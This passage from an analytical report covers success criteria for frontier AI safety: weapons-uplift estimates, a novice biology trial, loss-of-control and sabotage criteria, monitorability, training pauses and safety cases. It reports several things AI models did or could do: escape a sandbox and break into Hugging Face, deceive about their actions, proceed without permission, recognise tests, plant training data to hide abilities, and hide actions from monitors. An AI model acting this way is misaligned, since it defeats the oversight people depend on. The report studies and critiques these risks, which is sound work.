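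AI could also increase the number of attempts by making attacks seem easier. Clymer and colleagues assume that this number stays fixed. If the protected model raised it from two to three a year in the example, the added harm would be 35 deaths rather than 19. They accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values, such as a high number of attempts. Values that are too cautious could make the calculation always show danger, which would burden companies and might lead people to ignore the calculation.

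### Responding when a safeguard fails

Someone may discover a universal jailbreak after the model's release. Clymer and colleagues simulated this and found that, with their example inputs, the risk took three months to rise above the limit because attackers needed time to use the model's help. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore stay below the limit.

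Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month figure is arbitrary. The method wouldn't suit a threat that an attacker could carry out within days, and the simulation leaves out the possibility that news of the jailbreak would attract more attackers.

The developer would have to redo much of this work for novel weapons. The safety case covers only novices who use the product in one type of attack, and it relies heavily on expert judgement. Experts judge, for instance, that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answered requests a day, but a team of scientists might. The red team also has to be at least as skilled as the attackers and have similar resources, which is much harder to arrange when the attackers are a well-funded team.

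### RAND's security levels

Safeguards on the product do not slow down someone who steals a copy of the model. In the example, a stolen copy that reached every attacker would raise the number of expected deaths added each year from 19 to 119. A 10 percent chance of such a theft would therefore add about 10 expected deaths in the first year. To keep this below one, the developer would have to reduce the chance of theft to 1 percent.

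RAND's security levels help a developer decide how much protection it needs by starting from who might steal the weights:

| Level | Attackers the security should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading cyber organisations, such as state agencies, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable of these organisations in their top-priority operations |

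Novices are unlikely to break into a well-defended company, which may explain why Anthropic recommends only precautions against opportunistic theft for known weapons. A well-funded team could hire professional criminals, and a state could steal the weights for its own weapons programme or pass them to others. Level 3 is designed to stop such criminals, but stopping a leading state agency requires at least level 4, and even that may fail if the state makes the theft a top priority.

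Level 5 would address that remaining risk, but it may be out of reach. Anthropic quotes RAND's 2024 judgement that level 5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic makes no similar statement about level 4, but it hasn't promised to reach that level before it has a model that could help develop novel weapons. It also warns that the strictest protections in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action. A developer could therefore have a model that meets the threshold for novel weapons before it has the security that the criterion would probably require.

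### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much leading AI models with their safety filters switched off help novices in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that stood in for stages of building a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use these models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

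Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The researchers had expected many more participants to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

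Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, they combined data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI somewhat reducing novices' chances of success or more than doubling them.

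To see what this means for safeguards, suppose that the existing risk is 13 expected deaths a year, as before, and that the criterion allows the model to add one. Suppose also that an attacker's chance of success changes in the same proportion as success at a typical laboratory task:

| Effect of the unprotected model on success | Expected deaths added each year | Largest share of the added risk that safeguards may leave |
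|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | None | No safeguards needed |
| 1.42 times | 5.5 | 18% |
| 2.62 times | 21 | 5% |

The same trial could therefore justify either no safeguards or safeguards that remove 95 percent of the added risk. With ten times as many attempts, the upper estimate would require safeguards that remove 99.5 percent.

Applying the trial's results to a real attack adds more uncertainty. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to obtain themselves. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. A group more skilled at using the models might have done better.

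The reason for the small effect also matters. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video teaches practical skills better. But according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that they often contained wrong advice from the models. If wrong advice was a major obstacle, more accurate models could help novices considerably more, even if their practical skills stayed the same.

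### From laboratory skill to the risk of an outbreak

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people about the trial, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Respondents also estimated the chance that humans would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent.

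The survey also asked respondents what they would conclude if 25 percent of an AI group and 5 percent of an internet group succeeded in a later trial. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 percent to 0.7 percent. A fivefold improvement in the laboratory would thus roughly double the forecast risk. The table's proportional assumption would produce a larger increase, partly because the forecast includes accidents and attacks that don't involve novices. But an increase of 0.4 percentage points a year would still be 40 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier cyberattack criterion.

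The median respondent expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. METR (2026) published one organiser's account of why such evidence arrives late. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

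The organiser proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still informative. For months at a time, nobody would know how much a new model helped novices. A company might accept that uncertainty for a model it can restrict later, but not for one whose weights it has published. The organiser also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since developing good filters can take months.

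The trial provides little direct evidence about novel weapons because its participants were novices. Testing teams of experts would be harder because experts are more difficult to recruit and researchers would have to decide what counts as success at something nobody has done before.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic says ambiguous biology tests leave it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it can't make a strong argument that a model's risk is either low or high.

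Two studies from 2026 show how wide the zone can be. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The 95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, was just above the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks. The results are compatible because answering a question correctly is different from carrying out an experiment. But a developer that relied only on the computer tasks would conclude that its model helped novices a lot, while one that relied only on the laboratory trial might conclude that it hardly helped.

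A criterion can still lead to a decision if it specifies who has to prove what. If the developer must show that the added risk is low, it has to plan for a 2.62-fold effect and install strong safeguards. If a regulator must show that the risk is high before it can require safeguards, the developer can point out that the interval includes the possibility of no effect. Anthropic's required argument puts the burden of proof on the developer.

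A company can accept that burden but can't impose it on others. Anthropic reports that its uncertainty weakened the case for other companies and governments to act. A rival could use the same evidence to argue that safeguards were unnecessary, and attackers could then use the rival's model.

### Targets outside developers' control

Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports RAND's view that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon. RAND recommends several layers of protection, including restrictions on access, screening of the materials that attackers need, detection of misuse, and plans for deterrence and response. Suppliers and governments control several of these layers. The United States, for example, recently introduced rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

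Governments can also limit the damage from an attack that succeeds. For a contagious disease, society-wide criteria might look like this:

- Early detection: health agencies notice a new outbreak before 1,000 people are infected.
- Protective equipment: within a week, everyone who keeps hospitals, power, water and food supplies running has a suitable respirator.
- Vaccines: a vaccine is ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of scientists recognising the threat.

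The numbers for detection and equipment are invented, but the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, proposed the vaccine target in 2021 with support from the G7 countries. Regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

These targets depend on one another. An outbreak that doubles every ten days grows about a thousandfold in 100 days, so 1,000 infections would become about a million before the vaccine was ready. If respirators and other precautions slowed the doubling time to 25 days, there would be 16,000 infections instead. Detecting the outbreak at 100 infections rather than 1,000 would reduce either figure by a factor of ten.

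Auditors can check some of this before an attack by counting respirators or timing a practice response. Chemical weapons would need different targets, since their effects don't spread from person to person and vaccines don't help. These might cover how quickly hospitals can identify the chemical and treat the victims.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, described in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first aims are to improve early detection and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. These aims have no figures, so they aren't yet success criteria. The government could make them testable by specifying, for example, how many days earlier the lab should help detect an outbreak.

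### Success for the model or for society

The main reason to define success for a model is to hold its developer accountable. A developer controls its own filters and security, and assessors can test them before release. If the only criterion were that society survives an attack, every developer could leave the work to governments or competitors.

The main reason to define success for society is that one developer's safeguards can't stop an attacker from using someone else's model. Better detection and vaccines help no matter which model the attacker used, if any, and they also help against natural outbreaks. In the uplift model, these measures mainly reduce the damage $D$, although screening materials can also make an attack less likely to succeed.

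Combining the two approaches carelessly could cancel some of the benefit. Suppose the developer's criterion in the example allows its model to add up to 20 expected deaths a year, and the model adds 19 with safeguards. Governments then improve their defences so much that any attack would kill only a tenth as many people. Without safeguards, the model would now add about 12 deaths a year, so the developer could remove them all and still meet its criterion. Total expected deaths would then be about 13 a year, compared with about 3 if the developer kept the safeguards.

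A regulator could prevent this by setting separate criteria for governments and developers. Governments would aim to limit the total harm from attacks, while each developer would have to limit how much its model raised the chance of a successful attack. Better vaccines would then save lives without allowing developers to weaken their safeguards. The developer's limit would still need to account for other companies' models.

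## A worked case on loss of control

A terrorist who wants a model's help with a weapon plays no part in testing how dangerous the model is, but a developer's own models may help write the tests and analyse the results. If one of these models is itself the threat, the developer has to consider that it may have tampered with the evidence about its safety.

Loss of control roughly means that people can no longer effectively direct AI systems or intervene in what they do. Carlsmith's definition requires the systems to become the dominant actors on the planet. Anthropic's criterion applies much earlier, to sabotage that makes a catastrophe more likely.

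### Anthropic's criterion for sabotage

The criterion applies once people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some ability to pursue goals and deceive. Anthropic recommends that a developer then make a strong argument that its systems won't commit sabotage that causes "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For now, Anthropic is mainly concerned with systems inside AI companies, where the systems could interfere with the training of their successors.

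Suppose a model prepares training data for its successor and plants examples that teach the successor to hide a dangerous ability from testers. To decide whether this breaches the criterion, an investigator would first have to show that it was sabotage. The model could have got this aim from a rogue employee or by accident in training, since Anthropic counts both as sabotage. But if a software bug had added the same examples, it probably wouldn't be sabotage, even though the successor would be just as dangerous.

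Whether sabotage is irreversible depends on when someone notices it. If staff find the examples before training starts, they can delete them. If they find them a year later, after the successor has helped to build several other models, they may not be able to undo the damage. Anthropic says that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. This makes a breach of the criterion very hard to observe, because sabotage that the company notices in time usually isn't a breach.

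"Substantially higher odds" has no number or baseline. If the probability of a global catastrophe rose from 1 to 2 percent, the odds would roughly double, but a rise from 20 to 21 percent would increase them by only about 6 percent. Researchers can't measure such a change because they can't rerun history without the sabotage.

The word "later" means the breach happens when the odds rise, perhaps years before any harm. The developer would still have failed even if the world then avoided the catastrophe by luck. The word "global" excludes most incidents observed so far. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. This was a serious failure, but it probably didn't irreversibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe.

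An auditor therefore can't wait for a breach and has to judge the developer's argument. The developer can test part of that argument by having staff plant harmless changes in the training data and checking whether reviewers find them. If the reviewers found all 100 changes in a random sample, the developer could be 95 percent confident that they would miss fewer than 3 percent of similar changes. The result would be weaker evidence about changes that a capable model had designed to escape notice.

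Anthropic accepts that the argument may be simple at first and rely mainly on what models can't do. As models become more capable, the developer will probably also need restrictions, monitoring and evidence that its models don't tend to deceive people. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this criterion but doesn't guarantee it, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

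### The threshold for automated research

Opportunities for sabotage grow as models do more of the research. Anthropic has a separate threshold for automated research. A developer reaches it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of that automation, and is likely to accelerate further.

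Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year. Together they produce a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

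$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 9^2 = 81$$

The result is 81 rather than 18 because each year's improvement multiplies the last. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which normally takes three years. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough. Even if it doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, efficiency would improve ninefold and the total scaleup would be 27-fold, only one and a half times the normal rate.

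In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing this threshold. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a threefold scaleup a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate, since a ninefold scaleup is two threefold scaleups in a row. Anthropic wouldn't count this, because progress might then continue at the same pace rather than accelerate. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it makes the threshold less useful as a warning of sabotage, since models could be doing much of the research whether or not progress accelerates.

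Anthropic later announced that it had met this threshold, based partly on forecasts. The policy allows this because the company may "observe or expect" the doubling. Forecasts are hard for outsiders to check, but a company that instead took six months to confirm the doubling by measurement would already have made a normal year's progress.

Beyond the threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that their models wouldn't make even state-backed users or thieves significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Developers should make similar arguments about employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive, and should also argue that the models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by themselves. Because models might by then do much of the risk assessment, developers should carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated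 key evidence. Anthropic promises to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, but it doesn't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

### What one workshop considered the bare minimum

In 2024, a group of international scientists called for a red line under which no AI system could improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They left open what would count as meaningful approval. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, report on a two-day workshop that tried to make the idea more concrete. Its 20 participants came from academia, industry, civil society and government, and they broadly agreed on two thresholds and four recommendations:

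| By the time AI agents can | Main threats | Recommendations for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Automate most of a company's research and engineering | Agents sabotage safety work or use the company's computers for unauthorised projects | Thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested for safety; be able to detect serious misuse of computing power |
| Dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities | Governments and safety measures fall behind; dangerous systems spread | Quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks; prevent people and AI systems from stealing critical software |

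A company crosses the automation threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This would happen well before agents could replace the whole staff, which is what one part of Anthropic's threshold requires. A company is unlikely to take its agents away to test this, so the workshop suggests tracking how much code agents write, how long a task they can complete, and how helpful staff find them.

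To meet the acceleration threshold, agents must be able to quickly reach capabilities that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They must do so within a year, for example, with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. They must also need less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. This limit is high enough that, at the upper end, a criminal group that stole the software couldn't afford to use it this way, though a state might.

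The recommendations follow from the threats. People who do the research themselves learn how a system was trained, but they can lose that knowledge when agents take over the research. Governments that test models only before public release won't notice dangers that emerge inside a company. The recommendations are less precise than the thresholds, and they don't specify how an auditor could tell whether staff "thoroughly understand" a model's training. The workshop adds that developers shouldn't rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them.

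Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that waited for a threshold would be too late. A developer that needs two years to prepare, and thinks a threshold is equally likely to arrive in one, two, three or four years, has a 25 percent chance of being late if it starts now and a 50 percent chance if it waits a year. The developer may not know when it is late, because the workshop proposed no specific metric for the acceleration threshold.

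### Limiting access instead of relying on alignment

A developer may never be certain of a model's goals, but it can control much of what the model has access to. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, base their approach to loss of control on this. They describe a future "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire by themselves, enough capabilities, resources and access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault unrelated to misalignment.

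Stix and colleagues expect society to reach this state eventually unless it strategically handles the pressure to use AI in more critical settings. They also doubt that anyone will eliminate every catalyst, since even a well-aligned system can malfunction. They therefore aim to keep the vulnerability in "perennial suspension", so that a catalyst never leads to a loss of control.

They suggest controlling where and for what purpose people use a system, what it can affect, and what it has permission to do. For a system that plans maintenance at a power station, the operator would treat this as a high-stakes setting, ask whether the system needs a connection to the plant's controls at all, and perhaps allow it to read data but not change settings.

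An auditor can check a list of permissions much more easily than a model's goals. The restrictions also limit the damage from malfunctions, which alignment wouldn't prevent. A company can adopt them now, before researchers solve alignment.

But a list of permissions shows only what a system is supposed to be able to do. OpenAI didn't permit its models to reach Hugging Face. Because the definition includes access that a system could acquire by itself, an auditor still has to judge the system's capabilities. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access.

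Restrictions also make a system less useful. A model that can't change code can't sabotage it, but it also can't do the engineering the company wants. Competitors that grant more access might then gain an advantage. In Carlsmith's terms, restrictions may handle the problem without solving it.

"Perennial" is also a demanding standard. Suppose AI systems are in a position to cause a loss of control 10 percent of the time, and a catalyst occurs in 2 percent of years. If the two are independent, the risk is 0.2 percent a year, or about 9.5 percent over 50 years. But a misaligned system might wait until it had enough access, which would make the catalyst more likely to occur when society was vulnerable.

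OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment, so it depends heavily on isolation during training. Alignment becomes more important as models gain broader access after training. Limiting access is therefore a good criterion for training and testing, when a model needs little contact with the outside world. For a model that runs important systems, the developer also needs evidence about how it will behave.

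### Evidence that a model can distort

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1 percent of real tasks, but recognises 90 percent of tests and never breaks the rule in those. Testers would see violations in only 0.1 percent of tests. If they knew what share of tests the model had recognised, they could multiply by ten to estimate the real rate.

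Developers look for signs that a model has recognised a test partly in its reasoning trace, the text it produces as it works through a task. If the model mentions only half of the tests it recognises, the testers would think it had recognised 45 percent of all the tests. They would then estimate the rate of violations at about 0.18 percent, less than a fifth of the true rate.

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean the ability to detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September 2026 that the reasoning of the company's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Three safety researchers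 whom OpenAI had dismissed warned its board that human supervisors could become unable to understand such reasoning. OpenAI accuses the three of sharing sensitive information improperly, which they dispute. One of its research managers wrote that he fully agreed with their recommendations.

A developer could make this a condition for release by requiring each model to be at least as easy to monitor as the previous one. Astra would probably have failed that requirement, by Pachocki's account. The rule would have to prevent developers from training models to write harmless-looking reasoning, because that could improve the score while making the reasoning less reliable. OpenAI's training guidelines call for preventing training on reasoning traces.

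Bad test results are usually easier to trust than good ones, because a misaligned model has little reason to look worse than it is. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. These results justified caution even if the model had recognised some of the tests, but a clean result would have been much weaker evidence of safety.

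How much a clean test result lowers the estimated risk depends on how often the tests would catch a problem. Suppose experts think there is a 5 percent chance that a model has sabotaged its successor, and the company investigates and finds nothing. If the investigation would catch 90 percent of such sabotage, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. If it would catch only 20 percent, the chance is still about 4 percent.

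### Stopping and resuming training

OpenAI has written fairly precise rules for stopping. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning (in which models learn from scores on their actions) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new rule for serious security alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, even if no one has proved that the model is dangerous. This makes sense because an unnecessary pause usually does much less harm than a missed escape.

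The conditions for resuming were vaguer. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it sought "more evidence of alignment", a condition that almost any favourable result could satisfy. It paused again on 20 September, after a model in training exploited a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

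This condition specifies neither the safeguards nor the evidence that would justify confidence in them. OpenAI alone decides when it is confident, and it has commercial reasons to become confident quickly. A *New York Times* investigation, which DT Next published as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reports that two employees warned executives about inadequate monitoring months before the Hugging Face incident. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that models could be released on time. OpenAI says it takes security concerns seriously.

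OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and announced this on 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its training environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining services that connected the environment to the outside. OpenAI repaired software, tightened restrictions and removed live internet access from frontier training.

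In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is closer to a testable criterion, but it still permits a difficult route that a capable model might manage, or an easy one that the monitors would notice but might respond to too late. The attackers were also AI models. The flaws the attackers found are good evidence because engineers can check them, but their failure to find an easy hidden route is informative only to the extent that they were skilled and searched hard.

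Outside evidence was limited as well. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

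A more usable condition would specify in advance who does the testing and which results would keep training paused. For example, OpenAI could have promised to stay paused if outside testers, using its best models for two weeks, reached the live internet without setting off an alert. A fixed test might miss a new kind of danger, but a general requirement to be confident lets the company stay paused for reasons it hadn't foreseen. The company could use both, treating the test as a minimum and using its own judgement only to extend the pause.

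### Safety cases for training

OpenAI took a step in this direction three days before it resumed. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, each document would be a full safety case, but the company calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that safety cases for AI may not be able to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

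Bu Shuqing reported the details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A safety case should cover the model's alignment, its isolation and the monitoring of its behaviour. Another employee writes a dissent, looking for gaps and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and the company must be ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem could invalidate the safety case.

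Under that last provision, if a newly discovered flaw defeats the claim that a model can't reach the internet, training should stop and restart only when the developer can support that claim again. But the guidelines don't set a maximum acceptable risk, so two executives could read the same safety case and disagree about whether it was good enough. The veto favours caution in that situation, although all three executives work for the company.

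Zvi considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if safeguards stopped it or the model gave up. If a company records only successful escapes, better isolation can make its models look better aligned when their escape attempts are just failing more often.

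### Developments since October

OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a model. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system, introduced in November, that can halt any research task within 35 seconds. Every agentic task needs an approved safety case, and if the system fails, it blocks all requests to the models until it works again. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, had criticised the company after leaving in October. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited an earlier kill switch that failed to stop a rogue agent, and argued that AI companies have much less redundancy than the nuclear industry or aviation.

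The conditions for giving models more freedom remain vague. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that frontier training will stay offline until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI hasn't said what those improvements would be.

Outside assessors may help to define them. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that a six-person team from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims:

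- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't cause them to attempt subversion.
- They haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Each claim is specific enough for a finding to contradict it. For example, the third claim would be false if Apollo found a single attempt at subversion in the records of internal use. The claims also depend on one another, because a lack of recorded attempts means little if monitors couldn't have detected them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Zvi argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

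## Judging whether a criterion is met, and changing it

Even if Apollo Research confirmed all four of its claims about OpenAI's models, someone would still have to explain why those claims make the models safe enough to use. A safety case contains that explanation. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them.

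### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system, and evidence is data such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a developer claims that criminal groups can't get its model to help them attack a power grid, and its evidence is that ten hired teams tried for two weeks and failed. The argument still has to establish that:

- the teams were at least as skilled as the criminals
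- they tested the same model and filters that customers will use
- criminals won't keep trying for much longer than two weeks
- the developer will find and fix new jailbreaks after release.

Some authors leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A reader could check that the tests took place, but not whether they were the right tests.

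A reviewer should first challenge the necessary step with the weakest support. Suppose all four steps above are necessary and independent, and the reviewer is 95 percent confident in three of them but only 60 percent confident that the teams were skilled enough. The argument then has about a 51 percent chance of being right. If better evidence about the teams' skill raised the 60 percent to 80 percent, that chance would rise to 69 percent. Removing all doubt about one of the other steps would raise it only to 54 percent.

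Writing the argument down can also help the developer. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that preparing a public report on Anthropic's safeguards helped the company see its biggest weaknesses. Staff who later wanted to change a safeguard knew they would have to explain the change in the next update.

But a developer can also write a safety case just to justify a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety", and cite a 2009 review of the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan. A reviewer can check for it by asking what the developer changed because of the safety case. If nothing changed, either the system was already safe or nobody looked thoroughly for problems.

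### What AI safety cases lack

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. In older industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and update it until they retire the system. AI developers mostly use safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. Aerospace engineers test engines by firing birds at them, but they also rely on decisions they made throughout the design. A comparable case for an AI model would cover, for example, what the developer removed from the training data and whether it chose a design whose reasoning people can read.

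AI safety cases also lack a consistent way to identify hazards. Suppose a developer finds that its model sometimes pursues the wrong goal. That flaw might count as a hazard straight away, or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Two developers could therefore find the same flaw, and only one would have to deal with it.

Shared standards would help settle such questions. Carmakers can follow an international standard that specifies how much risk reduction a part needs, while AI developers set their own safety levels. Feakins and colleagues add that none of the AI safety case research they cite had been through formal peer review.

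The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers understand fairly well why a turbine blade breaks, but AI developers often can't predict how a training decision will change a model's behaviour. A complete record of those decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a similar record for an aircraft. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not transfer to AI. In their worked example, they arrange published research into an argument but don't assess a real system. Still, OpenAI's October 2026 proposal to require safety documentation before training continues is a step towards what they recommend.

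Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite as a critic, thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence and publishing risk reports. People who set out to argue that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. Karnofsky similarly prefers Anthropic's Risk Reports because they describe the level of risk, whatever it is, while a safety case starts from the premise that the developer has met a standard. Someone must still compare the reported level of risk with a limit to judge whether a criterion is met.

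### How company frameworks score

Most companies haven't published enough for anyone to make that comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. On each criterion, a company got 0 percent if it didn't mention the practice and 100 percent if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the results.

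Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, for a version of its policy it has since replaced. OpenAI scored 33 percent, and Cohere was lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

| Area | Median | Highest company score | Score for copying every best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
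| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Companies could improve their governance a lot by copying one another, and banks and nuclear operators have long experience with risk committees and auditors. Copying would help much less with risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good enough methods.

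The criterion closest to paired indicators is whether a company shows that its required controls keep the risk below its tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 percent, because it explained why it matched particular security levels to particular capabilities. OpenAI and Meta scored 25 percent, and half the companies scored 10 percent or less. No company showed in advance that it had set its thresholds correctly.

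They could hardly have done so, because none had expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but didn't specify what probability of such harm it would accept.

These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company could score well even if its threshold was far too high or it broke its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had promised to share evaluation results. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, so a low score partly means that a company disagreed with their approach. Three of them also worked on the assessment, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

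Some scores are debatable too. Stelling and colleagues report that no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, but xAI's limit of 1 in 20 answers on its internal benchmark seems to be one. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 21 percent. Small differences between companies are therefore not very informative. The very low scores for risk tolerance across the industry are harder to attribute to disagreements over scoring, and readers can check them against the published quotations and reasons.

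### Whether the frameworks imply too much confidence

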